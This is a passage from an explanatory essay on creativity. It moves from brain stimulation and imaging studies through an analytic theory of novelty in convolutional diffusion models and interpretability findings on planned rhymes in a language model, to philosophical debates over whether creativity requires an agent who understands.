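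Stimulation mostly shows what happens when brain activity is disrupted. In *Enhancing creativity with covert neurofeedback*, Luchini, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to improve people's ideas. They measured brain activity by shining near-infrared light through the scalp, and rewarded 15 people whenever an area of the default mode network and an area of the executive control network were active together. Another 15 people had the same training, but with an area involved in movement replacing the executive one. The participants did not know which brain activity the training targeted. About a day later, the first group gave more original answers on the alternate uses task, and the second group reacted faster in a test that required them to press a button for some signals but not others. Practice or enthusiasm would not easily explain why each group improved on a different test. This is the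 best designed of the three experiments, though it is small and needs repeating.

### Damage that helps

Imaging studies of creativity have reported activity in many different brain locations. In *Mapping Neuroimaging Findings of Creativity and Brain Disease*, Kutsche, Taylor and colleagues (2025) asked whether these locations might belong to one circuit. They collected 415 locations from 36 studies, whose 857 participants had improvised music, drawn, written or done divergent thinking tasks. They then used scans of 1,000 other people at rest to find what each location was connected to.

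In about 31 of the 36 studies (86%), the active locations had negative connections to the right frontal pole, an area just behind the forehead. This means that activity in those locations tended to be high when activity in the frontal pole was low. The pattern was specific to creative tasks. Neither random locations nor locations from working memory studies showed it. A separate set of 30 imaging studies gave a similar result.

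If the frontal pole holds creative activity back, damage to it should harm creativity less than damage elsewhere, and might even help. Kutsche and colleagues looked at earlier results from 56 patients with brain injuries. Those with damage to the side of the frontal lobe did worst on creative tasks. Those with damage to the frontal pole did best and even seemed to have improved, though the improvement was not statistically significant.

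Dementia shows a similar contrast. Some people start painting or become more creative when they develop semantic dementia, in which they gradually lose the meanings of words. In that disease, 75% of the locations of tissue loss had positive connections to the frontal pole. In another form, which makes speech slow and effortful, 68% of the locations had negative connections. One published case describes an artist with this form whose creativity declined.

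Kutsche and colleagues suggest that the frontal pole may help us judge and censor our own ideas, so that losing it releases ideas we would otherwise suppress. This is speculative, as they acknowledge. The connectivity data came from healthy people rather than the patients, and a single case is very little evidence of a decline. The direct test would be to inhibit the right frontal pole in healthy people and see whether they become more creative, but nobody had done this when the paper appeared.

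### Dietrich's objection

The psychologist Arne Dietrich thinks much of this research looks for something that does not exist. In *Where in the brain is creativity?*, Dietrich (2024) compares it to phrenology, the nineteenth-century practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. Phrenologists assigned secretiveness a place in the brain. People can be secretive, but nobody now expects to find a part of the brain that handles all secretiveness and nothing else. He thinks the same is true of creativity. If painting, mathematics and parking a car use different parts of the brain, then doing them creatively should too.

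He is especially critical of the alternate uses task. People can be creative through divergent thinking, but also through the opposite method of working through the possibilities and eliminating those that fail, as Edison often did. People also use divergent thinking and the default mode network for many things that are not creative. An earlier review, Dietrich and Kanso's *A review of EEG, ERP, and neuroimaging studies of creativity and insight* (2010), concluded that creative thinking does not depend critically on any one mental process or brain region.

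Kutsche and colleagues' common circuit is partial evidence against this, since it covers music and drawing as well as thinking of uses for objects. But they derived it by comparing creative tasks with uncreative ones in a scanner, the method Dietrich distrusts. The circuit might reflect something these short tasks share, such as having to produce an idea on demand. In *Creativity beyond the isolated mind*, Neroni (2026) sensibly concludes that such findings apply to particular ways of producing ideas, not to creativity in general.

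Dietrich's objection does not support dualism. He thinks creativity has no neural signature of its own because it consists of varying combinations of memory, attention and other ordinary processes, all of which he takes to be brain processes. The stimulation studies fit his view fairly well if the current disrupted memory.

### Brains near a critical point

Some researchers look for the source of new ideas in the overall dynamics of the brain rather than in particular areas. They borrow from the physics of phase transitions. Some transitions, such as water boiling, are abrupt, but others are continuous. An iron magnet gradually loses its magnetism as it heats up, until at about 770 °C it has none left. As *Self-organized criticality as a framework for consciousness* explains, a system with a continuous transition can sit exactly between its two phases, a state physicists call *critical*.

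*Creative cognition and systems biology on the edge of chaos* (2014) applies a related idea to creativity. A very orderly brain would keep returning to familiar thoughts, and a chaotic one would produce thoughts unconnected to anything useful. A brain between the two could produce thoughts that are new but still connect with what the person already knows. On its own, this account comes close to restating the definition of creativity as novelty plus value.

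Yellin, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive proximity to criticality underlies amplification of ultra-slow fluctuations during free recall*, have a more precise model. They simulated a network of 240 units that excite one another, with a number G for the overall strength of the excitation. If G is below 1, a disturbance dies away. If G is above 1, it grows until the units reach their maximum rate. In a simplified version of the network, the time a disturbance takes to fade to about a third of its size is

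T = 20 milliseconds / (1 − G)

where 20 milliseconds is the time for a unit on its own. When G is 0.5, T is 40 milliseconds. When G is 0.95, T is 400 milliseconds, and raising G by about 1%, to 0.96, increases T to 500. So near the critical point, a slight change in the connections has a large effect on how long activity lasts.

The simulation matched recordings from the brains of resting patients when G was about 0.95. When people freely recalled pictures, the slow fluctuations in their visual areas became stronger, and raising G by 1% reproduced this in the simulation. The researchers suggest that stronger fluctuations make stored patterns more likely to come to mind, and that musicians' brains may change in a similar way when they improvise.

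This study did not involve any creative task, however, so the link to creativity is a conjecture. The researchers could also match the recordings by leaving G unchanged and giving the units a little extra input, so the fit does not show that recall moves the brain closer to the critical point. Their critical point lies between activity that fades and activity that keeps growing, which is not the same as a boundary between order and chaos, so evidence for one proposal is not automatically evidence for the other.

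### The brain as the soul's instrument

Even if an electric current can make someone's ideas less original, that does not prove that the brain produces them. A substance dualist can reply that the brain is only the soul's instrument. Damaging a violin makes the music worse, even though the violin did not compose it. Descartes himself wrote that the mind depends heavily on the condition of the body's organs. William James, in a lecture published in 1898, suggested that the brain might transmit thought as a prism transmits light, without producing it.

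In the simplest form of the dualist reply, the soul has the ideas and the brain passes them on to the mouth and hands. If so, brain damage should garble or silence people's ideas but not make them more ordinary. The stimulation studies do not fit this prediction well. Shofty and colleagues included only patients whose speech and comprehension survived stimulation, and these patients still thought of fewer uses. Bartoli and colleagues' patients gave sensible but slightly more obvious answers, and their reports of their wandering thoughts did not change.

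The dualist therefore has to add an assumption to explain the results, and the two considered here both give the brain part of the creative work. One possibility is that the soul needs the brain to search memory, and can't think of a new use for a shoe without first getting the facts about shoes. Another is that the soul thinks of the original use as easily as ever, but the stimulated brain lets only the common ones through. The brain would then have to distinguish original ideas from common ones, which is also part of creative work.

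To explain gains after damage, the dualist needs a further assumption, because breaking an instrument rarely improves it. The dualist could say that some parts of the brain hold the soul back, so losing them sets it free. James's comparison allows for this, since a damaged filter may let more light through. A physicalist also has to suppose that one part of the brain inhibits another, so the gains are not a special problem for dualism, and the evidence for them is weak anyway. But the dualist must now say which parts help the soul and which hinder it, and can only find out by studying the brain, because positing a soul does not help predict where damage will do harm.

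If physicalism is true, changing the brain in the right way will almost certainly change people's ideas. If substance dualism is true, this might happen, but people might also keep all their creative powers as long as they can still communicate. Suppose, for illustration, that dualism makes these two outcomes equally likely. Then finding that ideas do depend on the brain halves the odds of dualism relative to physicalism. A dualist can avoid this by building the dependence into the theory from the start, but this makes the theory more complicated, and so less likely to be true before we look at any evidence.

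Halving the odds does not refute dualism, and further studies of the same kind won't each halve them again. People have known for thousands of years that wine and blows to the head affect thinking, so today's dualists have already allowed for some dependence of the mind on the brain. No experiment of this sort could rule out a soul that needs the brain at every step. The results also don't count against property dualism, because property dualists already expect changes in the brain to change the mind.

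Dietrich says some artists have continued to produce creative work after serious brain damage. Dietrich also thinks the brain can reach a creative result by many routes. If so, these artists may have used a route that was still intact. A dualist might cite such cases, but they would support dualism more strongly if no remaining part of the brain could have done the work.

### From a shoe to a symphony

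The alternate uses task may involve some of the abilities a composer needs, such as searching memory and rejecting the obvious, but it leaves out most of the others. A composer has to remember themes, develop them, imagine how they will sound on different instruments, reject most of what he writes and start again, often with a tradition to draw on and an audience in mind. Composing can also take much longer. Patients in these experiments had a minute for each object, while Beethoven had wanted to set Schiller's "Ode to Joy" to music for about thirty years before he did so in his Ninth Symphony.

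The studies also explain very little even about how people think of uses for a shoe. They identify networks of many millions of nerve cells, but we know little about how those cells produce an idea. At best, researchers can predict that a score will go up or down, but not that a patient will still think of using the shoe as a door stop and no longer think of balancing it on his head.

Better recordings should help, but if melodies are weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, there will be no shortcut to deriving any particular one. It seems more realistic to hope to explain general abilities, such as how a composer keeps an unfinished theme in mind while trying endings.

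## An image generator whose novelty can be derived

Researchers can explain some machines in much more detail than they can explain a brain. Diffusion models are the kind of program behind image generators such as DALL·E and Stable Diffusion. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) gives formulas that roughly predict each picture that certain small diffusion models will produce. The predictions hold even for pictures that look very different from anything in the training data.

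### From noise to an image

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. Before a diffusion model can make images, a program spoils a set of training images by shrinking their numbers towards zero and adding random noise:

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

As noise is added to an image, the number a falls from 1, where the image is untouched, to 0, where only noise is left. A neural network receives many of these noisy images and learns to estimate the noise in each one.

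To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise and uses the network's estimates to remove a little at a time. It only needs the direction in which to change the current picture to make it more probable, as Neogi and Iqbal (2026) explain in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*. This direction is called the *score*, and the program can use it without calculating how probable every possible picture is. In the version that Kamb and Ganguli mostly use, only the starting noise is random, so a given model always turns the same noise into the same picture.

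### Why a perfect model would only copy

For any set of training images, we can write down the ideal score exactly:

s(φ) = Σ w(x) × (√a x − φ) / (1 − a)

w(x) = exp(−‖φ − √a x‖² / 2(1 − a)) / Σ exp(−‖φ − √a y‖² / 2(1 − a))

- φ is the current noisy image, and s(φ) is its score.
- x is a training image, and the first sum runs over all of them. The sum in the second line also runs over all of them, under the name y.
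- √a x is the shrunken version of x, so √a x − φ is the change that would turn the current image into it.
- ‖φ − √a x‖² is the squared distance between the two. To get it, we square the difference at each pixel and add up the results.
- w(x) is the probability that φ started out as x, given that it started out as one of the training images. These weights add up to 1.

At each step the program adds a small multiple of φ + s(φ) to the current image φ. The score s(φ) pulls the image towards the shrunken training images, and the φ term undoes the shrinking.

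If the current image is slightly closer to one training image than to the others, that training image has a larger weight and pulls harder. This brings the current image closer to it, which increases the weight again. By the end, that training image has nearly all the weight, and the program has copied it.

Training aims for the best possible estimates of the noise, which correspond to the ideal score. So a network that did its task perfectly would never make anything new. The physicist Giulio Biroli described this paradox in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity*: "If they worked perfectly, they should just memorize". Most real diffusion models do make new images, so they must fall short of the ideal in some useful way.

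### Two restrictions

Kamb and Ganguli looked for the shortfall in *convolutional* networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. These networks have two restrictions:

- *Locality*: the output at each pixel depends only on a window of nearby pixels.
- *Equivariance*: if we shift the input, the output shifts by the same amount. The network therefore treats a patch in the same way wherever it lies in the image.

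Kamb and Ganguli then worked out the best score a model could have under each restriction. With equivariance alone, the formula stays the same except that the training set includes every shifted copy of every image. The only new images such a model can produce are therefore training images shifted sideways or up and down.

With locality alone, each pixel has its own set of weights, which depend only on how well its window matches the same part of each training image. Distant parts of the new image can then copy different training images. But a patch from the top left of a training image can only appear at the top left of the new image.

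With both restrictions, the formula compares each window with every patch from every position in every training image. A patch can then appear anywhere, and the number of possible pictures grows exponentially with image size. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a *patch mosaic*. They proved that each finished pixel has exactly the colour at the centre of the training patch that most resembles the pixel's surroundings.

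### A strip of ten pixels

We can work through a very small case by hand. Suppose that each image is a strip of ten pixels, joined at the ends to form a loop, and that the training set has one all-black strip and one all-white strip. Let black be −1 and white be 1. If S is the sum of the pixel values in a window, the weight of the white strip is

w(white) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2√a S / (1 − a)))

The ideal model uses the whole strip as its window. Suppose a is 0.25, the ten values add up to 2, and one pixel is −0.5. The white strip has a weight of 0.94, so the ideal model makes this pixel lighter. If the window is only one pixel wide, S is −0.5 for this pixel and the weight of white is 0.34, so the model makes it darker.

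Because black and white are mirror images in this example, the sum in each of these windows keeps the same sign from start to finish. We can therefore read the result off the starting noise:

```
starting noise     0.9 -0.4  1.3  0.2 -1.1  0.6 -0.3  0.8 -0.7  0.5
ideal model         W    W    W    W    W    W    W    W    W    W
one-pixel window    W    B    W    W    B    W    B    W    B    W
```

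The noise adds up to 1.8, so the ideal model makes an all-white strip. Its only possible outputs are the two training strips. With a one-pixel window, each pixel turns black or white independently, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outputs, and all but the two training strips are new.

With a three-pixel window, each finished pixel must match the majority colour in its window, so no pixel can differ from both of its neighbours. This leaves 122 possible outputs. Wider windows therefore give less novelty but more order.

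Equivariance makes no difference here, because an all-black strip looks the same however far we shift it. Equivariance does matter if we train the model on a single strip of five black pixels followed by five white ones. The table shows the number of possible outputs for each training set, with a one-pixel window wherever the model is local.

| Model | One black strip and one white strip | One half-black, half-white strip |
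|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 2 | 1 |
| Equivariant only | 2 | 10 |
| Local only | 1,024 | 1 |
| Local and equivariant | 1,024 | 1,024 |

For the half-and-half strip, locality alone gives nothing new because each position has had only one colour. Equivariance alone gives the ten rotations of the strip.

### Predicting individual pictures

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network, called ResNets and U-Nets, on four standard sets of small images. They then gave the same starting noise to a trained network and to their formulas, and compared the two pictures. They measured the match by r², which is 1 if the formulas account for all the variation in the network's pixels. These are the median values for whichever version of the theory and network matched best:

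| Training images | Median r² |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.94 |
| Clothes (FashionMNIST) | 0.94 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 0.95 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.96 |

Kamb and Ganguli had to take the window sizes in their formulas from the trained networks, whose windows start wide and shrink as the picture takes shape. But one window size for each stage could not contain the details of thousands of different pictures, so the match between the predicted and generated pictures is still strong evidence for the theory.

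The theory also explains why image generators draw people with too many fingers or limbs, a well-known fault that reminded Kamb of how embryos develop. Cells respond to their neighbours without any overall plan, and occasionally a hand grows an extra finger. The networks trained on clothes produced trousers with three legs and tops with three arms, and the formulas produced the same mistakes from the same noise. In the late stages the window is less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can turn into a trouser leg regardless of how many legs are forming elsewhere.

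For the U-Net trained on faces, the locality-only version of the theory fitted better, with a median r² of about 0.90. Eyes and mouths appear in much the same place in every training photo, so a network does better if it uses a pixel's position. The U-Net could do this because its window, unlike the ResNet's, could grow to cover the whole image, including the edges.

The theory is less successful with networks that have *attention* layers, which let any part of an image affect any other part. Many image generators use them. On 100 images from one such network, the median r² was about 0.77, which is less impressive given that the ideal model, which only copies, scored 0.48 on the same images. The network often seemed to turn the theory's jumbled mosaic into a recognisable object on a smoother background. Kamb and Ganguli leave a full theory of attention to future work.

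Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, found another limit when they extended the theory to images whose pixels can take only a few values. The formula predicts the network's output poorly when no training patch looks much like a pixel's surroundings. With eight possible pixel values, the formula and the network agreed on a pixel's most likely value 92% of the time for a 3 × 3 window and 82% of the time for a 7 × 7 window. There are about 10⁴⁴ possible 7 × 7 patches, and the 5,000 training images contained only about five million.

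### Why the networks fall short of the ideal

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to the way convolutional networks are built. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that it comes from the training images. In most photographs, a pixel resembles its neighbours much more than it resembles distant pixels, so its neighbours are the best guide to its true colour. Lukoianov and colleagues found that even the best *linear* denoiser, which takes a weighted sum of pixels, relies mostly on nearby ones. For specialised sets of images, it relied on very different patterns of pixels. The researchers used these patterns to build a formula that matched a trained network better than earlier formulas had.

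If only the training data mattered, networks trained on the same images would behave alike. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained slightly different U-Nets on the same 1,000 face photographs and gave them all the same starting noise. The networks differed in their *pooling* layers, *channels* and *padding*. Pooling layers shrink the image inside the network, so each extra layer widens the window. Channels are the separate features the network computes at each position. Padding determines what the network uses beyond the edge of the image.

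| Network | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard, with three pooling layers | New and fairly realistic faces |
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training photographs |
| Two pooling layers | Highly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels | Blurred faces |
| Padding that joins opposite edges | Images that ignore position |

Levine and Weiss conclude that neither the data nor locality alone can explain the results. The evidence that the data alone can't is strong, since all the networks had the same photographs. The evidence on locality is more mixed. Kamb and Ganguli would expect a wider window to lead to copying, and had found that joining the edges gives less structured images. But the network with fewer channels produced blurred faces even though it had the same maximum window as the standard one. Levine and Weiss also tested networks without locality. One with 1,000 hidden units copied the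 1,000 photographs, while versions with 500 and 100 units made new, less detailed images, so restrictions other than locality can also prevent copying.

The length of training matters too. Marion and Wu (2026) review the research in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*. They report that when the training set is small and training goes on long enough, a network often makes new images at first and later copies its training images. The time before copying begins grows in proportion to the number of training images. With a very large set, developers stop training long before that point. Marion and Wu think this largely explains why big models don't memorise, but not what they learn instead.

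These explanations are compatible. A network's design limits how wide its windows can be, and the training images affect which windows are useful. The U-Nets that eventually copied were evidently capable of copying all along, so their design cannot be the only reason they made new images earlier. But the patch mosaic can still correctly describe how certain networks make pictures at that stage, whatever the cause.

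### What kind of novelty is this?

A patch mosaic is a clear case of what Boden calls combinational creativity, or at least of the novelty it requires, because it joins old pieces in an arrangement that nobody has made before. The formulas contain only the training images, the starting noise, the window sizes and some arithmetic, so this kind of novelty does not need a non-physical ingredient.

The case also counts against Hausman's claim that nobody could predict a genuinely new thing, even in principle. Anyone with the training images and the starting noise can use the formulas to work out a good approximation of a picture before the network makes it. Hausman could reply that the picture is not genuinely new, but he would need a reason other than its predictability.

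The pictures are probably weakly emergent in both of the senses described earlier. They were unexpected, since researchers had long regarded locality and equivariance as mere technical limitations. Although the ten-pixel strip has a shortcut, the only known way to derive a realistic picture is to go through the steps, comparing each window with every training patch. Neogi and Iqbal are looking for something simpler. They found that in the early stages of making a digit, the link between distant pixels grows much as an equation for random motion predicts. The equation describes how pictures form in general but doesn't predict which picture will form.

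The theory does not explain why any of the pictures are valuable. Most of the 1,024 strips look like static. Marion and Wu distinguish *novelty*, which means not copying the training data, from *fidelity*, which means matching the kind of data the model learned from. Pure noise is perfectly novel but has no fidelity. If a model trained on photographs of faces has both, it will make new pictures that look like photographs of faces, but people decided that faces were worth photographing.

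The formulas don't refer to any purpose either. A fashion designer might add a third leg to a pair of trousers as a joke, but the model adds one because two distant patches of the image happened to turn into legs.

The three-legged trousers break a rule of ordinary clothing, so someone might call them transformational, but they have no effect on the model's later pictures. The model makes its next picture with the same formulas and the same training patches. Schoenberg, in contrast, went on to write other works without the rule about home keys after he dropped it.

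### Planned rhymes

The theory does not apply to language models, which use attention and do not rely on locality and equivariance. Researchers instead have to study them by looking for meaningful patterns of activity inside them and then changing those patterns.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) did this at Anthropic with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million *features*, each of which tends to activate for a particular word or idea. They used the copy to guess how features affect one another, then tested these guesses by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

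In one test, Anthropic asked a language model for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Anthropic had guessed that the model would compose the line with little forethought, because language models write word by word.

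When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended with "habit". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that it ended with "jaguar" when they suppressed the feature for the rhyme. The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" feature helped produce the word "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal.

Lindsey and colleagues then activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and 70% of the time the new line ended with the chosen word. The new lines did not always rhyme. One poem began with a bot named Claude, whose "responses" were "never flawed" in the original next line. With "green" activated, the bot instead "tried to be helpful and green".

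This is much more precise than the evidence from brain stimulation. Surgeons can make a patient think of fewer uses for a shoe, but these researchers could often choose the word that would end a line. The experiments also show that a machine can represent how a line will end and use that representation while writing the line, which the patch mosaic does not do.

But the researchers did not derive the poem. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, they uncovered only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

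### Are language models' abilities emergent?

People often call the abilities of language models emergent. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues used the word for abilities that large models have and smaller ones lack, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. One example was adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

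The jump may come partly from the scoring. Suppose each answer has three digits and a model gets each digit right independently. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is then the cube of its chance of getting one digit right. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% on whole answers correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% on single digits. Since the third model is about 13 times the size of the second, this looks like fairly steady improvement. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed that several supposed jumps disappear when researchers give credit for partly correct answers, though others doubt that this works for every ability.

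Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that an ability is emergent only if the network has developed a simpler internal organisation that lets us predict what it will do without following all its details. Similarly, we can predict the flow of water from its pressure and speed without tracking each molecule. They therefore think that sudden jumps are the wrong thing to look for.

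Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two ways complex behaviour can arise. In "knowledge-out" systems, simple parts following simple rules produce the complex behaviour by themselves, as the cells in the Game of Life produce a glider. In "knowledge-in" systems, much of the complexity comes from outside. Language models are knowledge-in systems because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. If training has in effect programmed an ability into a model piece by piece, Krakauer and colleagues would not call that ability emergent. The image generators are knowledge-in systems too, because every patch in a mosaic comes from a photograph or drawing that somebody supplied.

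One of the better candidates for emergence that Krakauer and colleagues reviewed is a small network that researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, although nobody had given it one. A later study suggested that this representation was a large collection of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence incomplete in this and every other case they reviewed. One of their worries was that models might be relying on memorised examples. The mathematical results of 2026 largely remove that worry for mathematics, since a model cannot have memorised a proof that nobody had found. But those results don't show whether the model has the kind of internal organisation that they require for emergence.

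The planned rhymes are a modest example of what they are asking for. If the feature for "rabbit" is active at the line break, we can make a fair guess at how the line will end without following billions of calculations. We can even trace the feature to the sound of "grab it", which activated features for words that rhyme with it. But to derive the couplet as Kamb and Ganguli derive a picture, we would need a formula that nobody has, one that leads from the training text and the first line to the second.

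## Whether creativity needs an agent who understands

Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to plan its rhymes, but many philosophers would still not call it creative, because they think only an agent can be creative. An *agent* is something that acts, which on the usual view means doing things for reasons.

### The snowflake argument

Berys Gaut, Dustin Stokes and Elliot Samuel Paul all hold that creativity requires agency. They point to things in nature that nobody made, such as snowflakes:

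1. A snowflake can be new and beautiful.
2. No snowflake is creative.
3. So being new and valuable is not enough to make something creative.
4. What the snowflake lacks is a maker who is an agent.
5. So nothing is creative unless an agent made it.

If present machines are not agents, then nothing they make by themselves is creative. In *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, Stokes and Paul show readers striking pictures and then reveal that a program made them. They expect readers to keep admiring the pictures but hesitate to call the program creative.

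Someone who believes that God designs each snowflake may well call snowflakes creative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this supports the argument that creativity needs an agent, because the believer calls snowflakes creative only after attributing them to one.

Fernandez objects that the snowflake example shows only that something is missing, and the missing thing might not be an agent. This is logically right, but spontaneity, the alternative Fernandez prefers, doesn't seem to be what is missing. A snowflake has no knowledge, foresight or routine to depend on, so it is independent of all three.

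Another possible reason snowflakes are not creative is that their beauty has nothing to do with why they exist. The water molecules would have frozen in the same pattern even if everyone had found the result ugly, whereas a poet keeps a line because it is good. This explanation does not mention agents, and it would allow some things that are not agents to count as creative, including evolution, since eyes exist partly because seeing is useful.

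Stokes and Paul's second argument is that to call people creative is to praise them, and we do not praise people for what they are not responsible for. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, reply that the word "creative" may express only approval. We can approve of a sharp knife without thinking it deserves credit. This seems right about the word, but it leaves open whether a creative person deserves credit that a knife does not.

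### What an agent might have to do

People who say that creativity needs an agent may have any of these demands in mind:

- *Having a goal*: the process steers towards a result and corrects itself when it goes off course. Even a thermostat does this.
- *Intending the result*: the maker has the result in mind, at least roughly, and acts in order to bring it about.
- *Evaluating*: the maker judges the work and keeps, changes or rejects parts of it accordingly.
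- *Being responsible*: the maker deserves credit for the work.
- *Caring*: it matters to the maker how the work turns out.

Gaut's own account combines several of them under the name "flair". Helliwell explains in *Can AI Create with flair?* that Gaut arrived at this account by excluding four kinds of case. Someone who produces a beautiful picture by accidentally spilling paint has no relevant purpose. Someone who mechanically tries every combination shows no understanding or skill. Someone who paints by numbers uses no judgement. And some chimpanzees keep adding paint until a trainer takes the picture away, so they do not seem to evaluate their work.

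Philosophers disagree about how much Gaut requires. Pearson and colleagues take him to require a conscious intention, while Helliwell thinks a purpose is enough. The difference matters for machines because a program can clearly have a purpose, in the sense of steering towards a result, but it is much less clear that it can intend anything.

### Hard cases

The spilt paint is the easiest of the hard cases. Susan Wolf imagines admiring an abstract painting in a friend's studio, then learning that it came from a bucket of paint the friend knocked over. You would probably stop crediting your friend with the composition. You might restore some of that credit if your friend had noticed how good the spill looked, studied it and painted the rest of the canvas to match. Gaut allows for this when he calls serendipity "the skilful use of chance, not pure luck".

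According to Wolf, we credit artists with a work when it shows something about them. This is a different kind of responsibility from being liable to blame or punishment. Stumbling into someone shows nothing about you, but giving them a slight push to get on a crowded train may show that you are impatient, even if nobody thinks you should be punished for it.

Fernandez replies that a community has to give this sort of credit, so it can be a condition of historical creativity but not of psychological creativity. This reply is weak, because a poet who burns all her poems still deserves credit even though nobody gives it to her.

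Philosophers disagree more about whether evolution is creative than they do about the spill. Rudolf Arnheim called evolution creative, as did Boden in later work. Adrian Currie and Derek Turner argue that it has a kind of flair without agency, because it is sensitive to circumstances and explores new possibilities, though it deserves no praise. Natural selection sorts good variants from bad, which nothing does for snowflakes. But it has no goal, and eyes evolved without anything aiming to produce them.

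In *automatic writing*, people have goals but try not to control the result. In 1919 the French poets André Breton and Philippe Soupault wrote *Les Champs magnétiques* by putting down whatever came to them, as fast as they could. They intended to write in this way, but they did not intend the particular sentences. Many readers consider the book a creative work, and it founded surrealist literature. If those readers are right, a creator need not intend a work in any detail and can leave most of the evaluation until afterwards.

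The last case is AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that evaluates the moves it generates. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate how likely each resulting position was to lead to a win. It also played out many possible continuations and dropped moves that turned out badly. On the 37th move of the second game, it made a play that hardly any human player would have considered. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but he said this move changed his mind and that "surely, AlphaGo is creative."

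Gaut had earlier called the chess computer Deep Blue "the epitome of an uncreative way to play chess", because it searched mechanically through vast numbers of positions. AlphaGo also searched, but Go has far too many positions to try them all, so it relied on what it had learned about which moves were worth considering.

Helliwell's main example of machine evaluation is a *generative adversarial network*, in which one network makes images and another scores them on how well they pass for training images. The first network uses the scores to improve. This is a weaker example than AlphaGo, because developers usually discard the scoring network when training ends, and the finished program makes images without evaluating them. Programs that write code, run it, find the errors and try again are more like AlphaGo.

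| Case | Goal | Intention | Evaluation | Responsibility | Caring | Creative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Spilt paint, left as it fell | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Evolution | No | No | Only natural selection | No | No | Disputed |
| Automatic writing | Yes | Only in outline | Mostly afterwards | Yes | Yes | Usually yes |
| AlphaGo | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | No | Disputed |

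People who disagree about whether AlphaGo is creative may agree on nearly every fact about how it works but differ on which of these things creativity requires. The snowflake example cannot resolve that disagreement, because a snowflake has none of them.

### Intending what you cannot foresee

Requiring creativity to be intentional seems to conflict with requiring it to be spontaneous. If McCartney had foreseen every note of "Yesterday" when he set out to compose it, he would already have composed it. So a creator cannot know the exact result in advance, but it is hard to see how anyone can intend a result without knowing what it is.

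Gaut accepts both requirements. He says a creator cannot follow an exact plan and must be partly ignorant of the end, the means or both. The intention must therefore be fairly general. A poet can intend to write a sonnet about her father and still be surprised by every line. Xie (2025), in *Human Creativity and AI*, also thinks the two requirements are compatible, because an intention can start the work and the process can then continue without conscious control.

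This fits Breton and Soupault, but McCartney was asleep and presumably didn't have even a general intention of writing a tune that night. We could say that his creative act was to recognise the tune as good, find its chords and work on the words for months. But the melody is what people admire most, and he had it before he did any of this.

The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan has a better answer. He argues that a work can be unintended without being an accident. If you strum a guitar tuned to a chord, the strings will sound good together because of the tuning, even if you weren't trying to play anything. In his view, experience and genes have similarly tuned a songwriter like Neil Young, and training has tuned neural networks.

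Pearson and colleagues object that a single good result could be a fluke. They think being creative means having an ability that depends on a functional organisation that could produce new and valuable things repeatedly. On this view, an intention is good evidence of the ability but isn't necessary for it. Earlier successes and the way someone responds to obstacles are also evidence. Emily Brontë published only one novel, but we can tell that *Wuthering Heights* wasn't a fluke because she planned it and solved many smaller problems as she wrote.

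This account gives the right results for McCartney, who wrote many other good songs, and for the spilt paint, since knocking over more buckets would mostly make a mess. Its result for evolution is less clear. Pearson and colleagues say that the ability must be goal-directed, "i.e., non-random", but these are different things, since natural selection is not random and has no goal.

They also argue that people now readily call AI creative, and report that the phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in books since about 2017. They admit that this is weak evidence, because some of those books may deny that AI is creative. The phrase can also mean AI for creative work, just as "creative software" means software for creative work.

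### The Chinese room

Gaut's objection to creative computers is that creativity takes some understanding, and computers may not have any. He relies on John Searle's Chinese room argument, published in 1980.

Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the rulebook tells him which symbols to pass back, identifying them only by their shapes. The rules are so good that his answers look like those of a native speaker. In effect, he is running a computer program by hand. With the step that Gaut adds, the argument is:

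1. Searle follows the program perfectly but understands no Chinese.
2. A computer that runs the program has nothing relevant that Searle lacks.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding.
4. Creativity requires some understanding.
5. So running a program is not enough for creativity.

Suppose someone asks the room for a poem about autumn and receives a good new one. Searle could not tell whether he had handed out a poem or a recipe, so he could hardly be the poem's author.

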